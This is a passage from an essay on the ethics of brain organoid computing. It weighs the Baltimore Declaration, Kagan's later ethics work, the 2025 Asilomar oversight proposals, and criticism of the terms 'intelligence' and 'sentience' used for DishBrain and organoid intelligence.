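The Baltimore Declaration contains a stronger commitment than any in the paper's ethics section. It tells researchers to watch for any possibility that organoids could develop "forms or aspects of consciousness" and to "mitigate and safeguard against this". This most naturally means that scientists should try to prevent consciousness in organoids. Kagan approved that wording as a coauthor.

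Kagan's later ethics papers put more weight on investigation. In the 2023 article on SBI, Kagan and colleagues treat possible consciousness as one of two main areas of concern, and want to balance usefulness against foreseeable harm and uncertainty. The Declaration mentions only organoids. Kagan and colleagues are more cautious in this respect, arguing that flat cultures and organoids lie on a continuum and that researchers need to work out where on it complexity begins to matter morally. On this view, using flat cultures doesn't by itself exempt Cortical Labs from the question.

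They also apply a "subsidiarity principle", under which scientists should run tests on whatever has the lowest moral status, and conclude that researchers should use SBI systems instead of animals wherever possible. This is a strong argument for using today's cultures, particularly if the alternative is a monkey. But it assumes that the cultures have lower moral status than the animals, and the Greely Dilemma suggests why that might change as the cultures improve.

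In a 2024 paper with Loeffler, Boyd and Savulescu, Kagan proposed using simple neural systems to study morally relevant states, meaning states that bear on whether a being's interests count. Boyd, like Kagan, had coauthored both OI texts, so both had committed to "safeguard against" consciousness before proposing to study the states that make it morally important.

The positions are compatible as long as the systems stay simple. Researchers can't guard against a state they can't recognise, and a small culture is a safer place to develop measurements than a large organoid. But cultures that certainly lack a morally relevant state can only show what its absence looks like. If researchers added complexity until such a state appeared, the experiment would succeed by producing what the Declaration tells them to prevent. Kagan's proposal and the Declaration would then conflict, and the Declaration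 offers no threshold for when to stop.

### The call for outside oversight

In November 2025, 17 scientists, ethicists and legal scholars called in the journal *Science* for a global effort to attend to research on brain organoids and assembloids, which are several organoids joined together. The Asilomar conference opened four days later, and 13 of the 17 are on its attendee list. Prabhune reported in *As Neural Organoid Research Accelerates, Scientists Discuss Ethics* that Greely helped organise it. The organisers chose the venue to recall the 1975 meeting there on the safety of recombinant DNA.

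The participants mainly complained that nobody oversees the field as a whole. Ethics committees review one proposal at a time, and no central register shows how much organoid research is under way. The stem cell society has substantially revised its guidelines three times in 18 years. Embedded ethics doesn't help with this, since an ethicist inside one laboratory sees only that laboratory's work. Ten teams could each take a small, defensible step without anyone assessing the combined result.

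The Asilomar Conference report therefore proposes continuous monitoring of publications, conferences and funding. Monitors would compare organoids with animals whose abilities are better understood and look for warning signs, such as sustained rhythmic activity or evidence that the tissue represents its own internal state. Participants also suggested making ethical review mandatory when organoids reach certain combinations of size, complexity and function. The largest organoids now have one to two million neurons, about as many as a honeybee, which scientists increasingly regard as possibly sentient.

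Participants still thought it unlikely that current organoids are conscious. Organoids lack the connections between thalamus and cortex that many researchers consider essential for consciousness in mammals. Unless transplanted into an animal, they also have no sense organs, no means of acting on the world and no body to regulate. These gaps are good reasons for calm about most organoid research, but OI researchers are trying to fill several of them. Their plan calls for sensory input, output and feedback. At the 2022 workshop, Karl Wahlin, a coauthor of the Declaration, described work on a visual circuit that combines retinal, thalamic and cortical organoids. OI projects are therefore among the first that a review trigger should cover.

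On biocomputing itself, the report mostly raises questions: whether donors should give extra consent, what moral status a hybrid of organoid and machine might have, and how to think about creating and destroying neural tissue just to compute with it. It describes the work so far as highly preliminary and records doubts about whether biocomputing meets a compelling need. Participants still wanted rules to cover such uses in advance.

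The Asilomar proposals leave some of the same gaps as embedded ethics. The working groups generally preferred guidance to binding regulation, and the report leaves defining thresholds to a separate academic discussion. It recommends spending two to three years drafting guidelines on matters such as animal welfare, consent and responsible communication, but does not list sentience in organoids among the topics. The proposals would add a view of the whole field and people outside the laboratory who could raise an alarm.

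The attendee list doesn't include Kagan or any other author of the OI paper or the Declaration, and nobody on it is described as working for a biocomputing company. The list doesn't show who was invited. Some attendees did have links to the OI group. Jeremy Sugarman works at the same bioethics institute as Kahn and Boyd, and Insoo Hyun led the only project that Smirnova and colleagues considered comparable to their own ethics work.

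The absence of companies matters because the participants' suggestions for making voluntary guidance work depend on journals and funders. Journals could ask for proof of ethical review, and funders could make grants conditional on following the guidelines. These are strong incentives for university researchers but weaker ones for a company like Cortical Labs, which can raise money from investors and sell its machines without publishing a paper. The report recommends bringing industry into the next stage.

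## Did the words "intelligence" and "sentience" claim too much?

*Organoid intelligence (OI)* did not claim that brain organoids think or feel. It defined its terms modestly and warned readers not to take them in the human sense. But "intelligence" and "sentience" suggest much more than anyone has observed in a dish, and most people who see the words will never see the definitions. Kagan had already met this objection over DishBrain, and his answers explain what he meant but don't justify the choice of words.

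### How the authors defined their terms

Smirnova and colleagues write that words such as "intelligence", "sentience" and "consciousness" describe human capabilities and "cannot be directly translated" to simple cell cultures. They use them for the basic functions that underlie those capabilities. A glossary at the end of the paper gives the details:

| Term | Meaning for people | Meaning for organoids |
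|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | The ability to acquire and apply knowledge and skills | None given |
| Learning | None given | Showing a response to a pattern of stimulation more often, and retaining it |
| Sentience | Conscious awareness of stimuli, without interpreting them | Basic responsiveness to sensory input such as light or heat |
| Consciousness | Being aware of and responsive to one's surroundings | A hypothetical state of being responsive to and "aware of" the environment |

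The definition of learning is the most useful because a laboratory can test it. The others have problems, and the glossary has no entry for intelligence in an organoid. The nearest entry is "intelligence-in-a-dish", described as a "vision" of cell models that perform computer functions and test substances, so "intelligence" in the field's name refers to an aim.

The glossary defines sentience so broadly that almost any living culture could qualify. Miller unintentionally shows this in his commentary on the paper, where he points out that ChatGPT can't react to a change in temperature, although "even the most basic cultured cellular system" can. By that definition, a dish of skin cells that reacts to heat would arguably be sentient. The glossary's organoid meanings of sentience and consciousness are also hard to tell apart, since the second only adds "awareness", which the glossary itself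 puts in quotation marks. This is awkward because the paper stresses elsewhere that the two must be distinguished.

The DishBrain researchers had used "sentience" in a similarly thin sense. They defined it as being "responsive to sensory impressions" through adaptive internal processes (quoted in Milford, Shaw and Starke, *Playing Brains*, 2023). A system had to learn how the world affects it and how its actions affect the world, and then infer from its input when to act. This definition is stricter than the one in the OI glossary, and the skin cells would not meet it, but neither definition requires feeling.

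### The dispute over DishBrain

The title of the DishBrain paper said that neurons "learn and exhibit sentience" but had no room for a definition. A news agency report on Medical Xpress (2022) opened with the researchers' phrase "intelligent and sentient behavior". One expert told the Science Media Centre (2022) that the work was "super cool" but that the dishes were "not SciFi style intelligence". In a blog post, The NESS (2022) accepted Pong as a metaphor for the experiment but called the title's claim "far more misleading".

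The most formal objection was *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish*, a letter to *Neuron* from Balci and a large group of colleagues. It appeared on 1 March 2023, the day after the OI paper, but concerned only DishBrain. According to the published reply, Balci and colleagues objected that the terms were unsupported and that Kagan's team had oversold its results, created "media buzz" and left out earlier research. They also worried that misunderstandings would fuel the ethical debate.

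Kagan, Razi and colleagues (2023), in *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience*, answered that they had meant "sentient" to be "deflationary". Researchers who work with the free energy principle give many everyday words a narrow mathematical meaning. "Surprise", for example, measures how improbable a signal is (−log *p* for a signal of probability *p*), and a "belief" is a probability distribution. "Sentient behaviour" belongs to the same vocabulary. The team also noted that other researchers had counted at least 71 definitions of intelligence, many of which fitted the team's own usage.

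This answers the charge that the team had no basis for its terms, but not the charge that the terms mislead. Many people think that a sentient being's interests matter for its own sake, whereas nobody grants a signal moral status because it is surprising. *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025) avoids "sentience" because some people use the word for mere responsiveness, with Kagan's papers as the example, and others use it for experiences that feel good or bad. The 71 definitions of intelligence hardly help either, because a reader is unlikely to guess which one an author means.

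Kagan and colleagues also defended their conduct. They had posted the results publicly in 2021, and comments on that version led them to add a clear definition of sentience. They had briefed experienced science reporters and had not claimed any cures. They conceded that, for lack of space, they had left out some of the earlier work that Balci's group identified. They reported that under 9% of the response to DishBrain was negative, but this is weak evidence that people understood it, because someone who believed that the cells could feel might also have responded favorably.

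The company's publicity was less careful. Milford and colleagues quote a 2021 Cortical Labs Medium post that described DishBrain as "an entirely new mode of being", lit with "the promethean fire of the human mind". The post isn't part of the scientific paper, and press material often exaggerates, but it still weakens the claim that the team took care not to oversell.

Milford and colleagues raise a different worry, which doesn't depend on Kagan's use of the word. They charitably accept his minimal definition and ask what follows from his team's own theory, the free energy principle. Mark Solms, a neuropsychologist, has developed that principle into a theory of consciousness, partly with Friston. He holds that rising uncertainty feels unpleasant and falling uncertainty feels pleasant. DishBrain received random pulses after every miss, which raised uncertainty. If Solms is right, a sufficiently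 complex successor might suffer whenever it missed.

Milford and colleagues then apply the philosopher Thomas Metzinger's four conditions for suffering. The system must be conscious, have a model of itself as the one having the experience, have preferences that can be thwarted, and be unable to distance itself from the bad state. They find no clear evidence that DishBrain suffered, and question whether its million or so neurons could make it conscious, but they can't rule out suffering in later systems. They want such work "strictly curtailed", with limits on the number and types of neurons and on the length of experiments, until researchers agree on how to measure consciousness and how much suffering to accept.

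The argument's weak step is from uncertainty to feeling. A scientist can use the free energy principle to predict behaviour without accepting Solms's theory, and Milford and colleagues acknowledge that not all predictive processes produce consciousness. It is still fair to put the argument to the DishBrain team, because Friston worked on both the experiment and some of the research on consciousness. The argument is a better reason to examine the feedback in larger systems than to curtail experiments on today's systems.

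### The first responses to the organoid paper

The OI paper's title contains "intelligence" twice and does not mention "sentience". *Frontiers in Science* published two favorable commentaries alongside the paper, and both made its claims sound larger.

Miller starts from the dictionary definition of intelligence, which is also the glossary's definition for people. He admits that an intelligent cluster of cells seems "ridiculous" on the surface, but argues that the biology makes the idea less far-fetched. He presents this as speculation, but his list of key points refers to "the intelligence capabilities possessed by brain organoids", as though somebody had demonstrated them. He also says that ChatGPT is not intelligent, because it only gathers and synthesizes written information. This is a much tougher standard than he applies to organoids.

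Quirion, Quebec's chief scientist, is more careful about the evidence and writes that much of the work "remains hypothetical". But in his editorial he calls the Pong cultures brain organoids, which credits organoids with learning that nobody had yet shown in them. He also suggests that an "innovation principle" should perhaps outweigh precaution in this case.

Quirion compared the 2022 workshop with the 1956 Dartmouth meeting, which established artificial intelligence as a field. The comparison suggests the best defence of the name "organoid intelligence": it could describe an ambition, just as "artificial intelligence" described what researchers hoped machines would do long before machines did much of it. That defence fails when people use the name for what organoids can do now.

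Popular accounts often claim too much. National Geographic's *Scientists want to build 'living' computers* calls the Pong culture a "mini-brain". Rowlands (2026) recommends a *Wired* feature by Claire L. Evans, *AI Is Dead. Organoids Are Alive*, on a page with the same title. The page's description says that lab-grown mini brains "could outthink neural networks" soon. Published experiments, such as the one with mouse organoids and a simulated pole, give no reason to expect that.

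In April 2023, the bioethicist Tsutomu Sawai and colleagues were already worried about such coverage. According to ASHBi (2023), Sawai's institute in Kyoto, they asked scientists, ethicists and the media to work together so that the public would not misunderstand brain organoids and restrict the research unnecessarily.

### Should scientists drop the name?

Nestor and Wilson (2025), in *Assessing the Utility of Organoid Intelligence*, want the field to stop using the term "organoid intelligence". Michael Nestor is chief scientific officer of Autica Bio, a brain organoid company, and Richard Wilson is a philosopher at Towson University. Some of their arguments are sound objections to the OI paper, but others rebut only a careless reading of it.

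Nestor and Wilson accuse OI's supporters of a category mistake, the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's term for putting something in the wrong logical category. In Ryle's example, a visitor sees a university's colleges and libraries and then asks where the university is. Nestor and Wilson think people make a similar mistake when they take organized electrical activity for sentience. This is a good objection to anyone who infers feeling from brain-like waves, but it doesn't apply to the OI paper, which uses "sentience" to mean only responsiveness. Nestor and Wilson also use the word inconsistently. In their introduction it means meaningful responses to stimuli, but in their conclusion it involves "subjective experience", which the OI paper never claimed for organoids.

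A related charge is reification, the treatment of an abstraction as a concrete thing. Nestor and Wilson object to treating spontaneous signals and changing connections as evidence that organoids can compute. The paper's definition of learning escapes this criticism because it requires a measurable change in behaviour, but other passages are open to it. Smirnova and colleagues write that an organoid's size theoretically equates to 800 megabytes of memory. The figure appears to come from dividing an estimate for the whole brain, 2,500 terabytes, by three million, the ratio of a brain's size to an organoid's. That calculation treats memory as proportional to tissue volume, whether or not the cells can store and retrieve anything.

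Nestor and Wilson base their argument about scaling on the drug industry. Under "Eroom's Law" (Moore's Law spelled backwards), the inflation-adjusted cost of bringing a new drug to market has doubled about every nine years, which they take as a warning that biological systems, unlike chips, don't improve predictably. The analogy is poor. By their own account, drug costs rose partly because new drugs have to beat good existing ones and pass stricter trials, and neither of these makes neurons harder to grow. The analogy is also a better reply to Quirion than to the paper, since he is the one who asks whether biology could prolong the progress that Moore's Law described. Their simpler point, that organoids vary and are unstable, does count against the paper's prediction of computers that could be faster and more powerful than silicon.

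Nestor and Wilson also fear that speculation about sentience will provoke needless regulation. They cite embryonic stem cell research and Chile, which wrote "neurorights" into its constitution after what they regard as inflated claims about mind-reading. This is a weak criticism of the paper, which asks whether organoids could suffer but doesn't assume that they can, and proposes no limit on experiments. However, the paper does invite the debate, and Nestor and Wilson are right that a programme to build learning and memory will lead to arguments about consciousness, even if it doesn't aim for consciousness.

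Dropping the term might calm some headlines, but the need for oversight doesn't depend on the name. In Stanford Law School's *As Brain Organoid Science Grows More Complex, So Do the Questions*, Greely points out that 20 connected organoids could be about as big as a mouse brain. Regulations govern the pain scientists may cause mice, but he says nobody regulates organoids. Lavazza and Chinaia write in *Human brain organoids and their ethical issues* that efforts to curb sensational claims can lead people to underestimate real ethical problems.

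Finally, Nestor and Wilson argue that a new label can attract grants, press and investors, though they don't accuse OI's founders of choosing it for that reason. The financial interests disclosed in the OI paper make it reasonable to ask whether money influenced the choice. But Nestor's company has its own interest in light regulation of organoids.

### The objections of organoid researchers

By late 2025 some of the leading organoid scientists were complaining too. Sergiu Pașca, a Stanford neuroscientist, told The New York Times that "the P.R. has gone way ahead of what's been done". The newspaper quoted him after describing start-ups that want to build AI computers around organoids, such as Biological Black Box of Baltimore, which advertises "a new computing life form". Pașca also said that "attributing intelligence to cells in a dish is ludicrous".

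His first remark is about companies' publicity and doesn't apply to the OI paper's definitions. The second is broader and fits the DishBrain paper, which attributes intelligent behaviour to cells in a dish. It also fits the phrase "intelligence-in-a-dish" in the OI paper's subtitle, unless readers know that the authors mean a vision.

Tony Zador, a computational neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, objects to the project itself. He told The New York Times that the attempt to match silicon AI with organoids is "fundamentally misguided", because neurons evolved for specific biological tasks and can't make an all-purpose computer. Feng Guo, who led the work on Brainoware, sees mostly "typical engineering problems", such as keeping the tissue alive. If Zador is right, organoids won't become general-purpose computers, whatever the field is called, though the medical uses the paper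 proposes could still work.

The complaint about the name became public with the November 2025 meeting at Asilomar. Megan Molteni reported for STAT, in *Brain organoid pioneers fear inflated claims about biocomputing could backfire*, that biocomputing was a "rather unwelcome development" to scientists who had founded the brain organoid field to study psychiatric and developmental disorders. They had some reason to take it seriously, since the National Science Foundation and DARPA, the US military's research agency, had put millions of dollars into organoid computing. In summarizing the article, STAT's *Why 'organoid intelligence' is causing a stir among scientists* (2025) names both companies' claims and the term "organoid intelligence", which Smirnova and Hartung chose, as possible causes of a backlash.

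These researchers rely on donated cells and public support, and a scandal over "thinking" tissue in a computer could harm a laboratory that uses similar tissue to study autism. Bold promises come from universities as well as companies. This Life Mag's *How Scientists Are Growing Computers From Human Brain Cells* (2025) mentions a proposal from the University of California, San Diego, to predict the path of Amazon oil spills with organoid systems by 2028. The same article concludes that claims of intelligence or consciousness are currently unsupported.

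### Would agreed definitions solve the problem?

Kagan's main remedy is better definitions. In their reply to Balci, Kagan and colleagues proposed that papers include glossaries for now and that researchers later agree on standard terms. They cited the forthcoming OI paper as an example of using a glossary. Kagan followed up in 2024 with *Toward a nomenclature consensus for diverse intelligent systems*, a call for researchers to agree on shared terms for intelligent systems, whether biological or silicon.

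Glossaries help specialists who read the whole paper, but not people who see only a headline, and the OI glossary doesn't define "intelligence", the field's central word, as it applies to organoids. A shared vocabulary would do more, especially if journals applied it to titles. The 2022 consensus on names for organoids and assembloids, which Pașca led, is a precedent. But that group named kinds of tissue, which people can examine under a microscope, whereas Kagan wants agreement on words for mental capacities, and researchers disagree about what those capacities are.

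Kagan has been more careful about consciousness. In a 2022 commentary, which Milford and colleagues summarize, he and three coauthors distinguished consciousness from the ability to respond to stimuli. They pointed to blindsight, in which people with damage to the visual part of the brain react to things they aren't aware of seeing. They saw no evidence of consciousness in current organoids and argued against a precautionary ban. Kagan therefore wasn't claiming to have made a conscious dish. But blindsight is a good reason to avoid the word "sentience", since few people would say that a patient who reacts to an unseen object is sentient of it.

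Kagan may have accepted some of the criticism. His 2023 overview of synthetic biological intelligence and his 2025 review both keep "intelligence" in their titles and leave out "sentience". In the short summary at the front of the DishBrain paper, Kagan and colleagues had already used a plainer description, writing that neurons can adjust their firing "in a way that suggests the ability to learn", without mentioning sentience.
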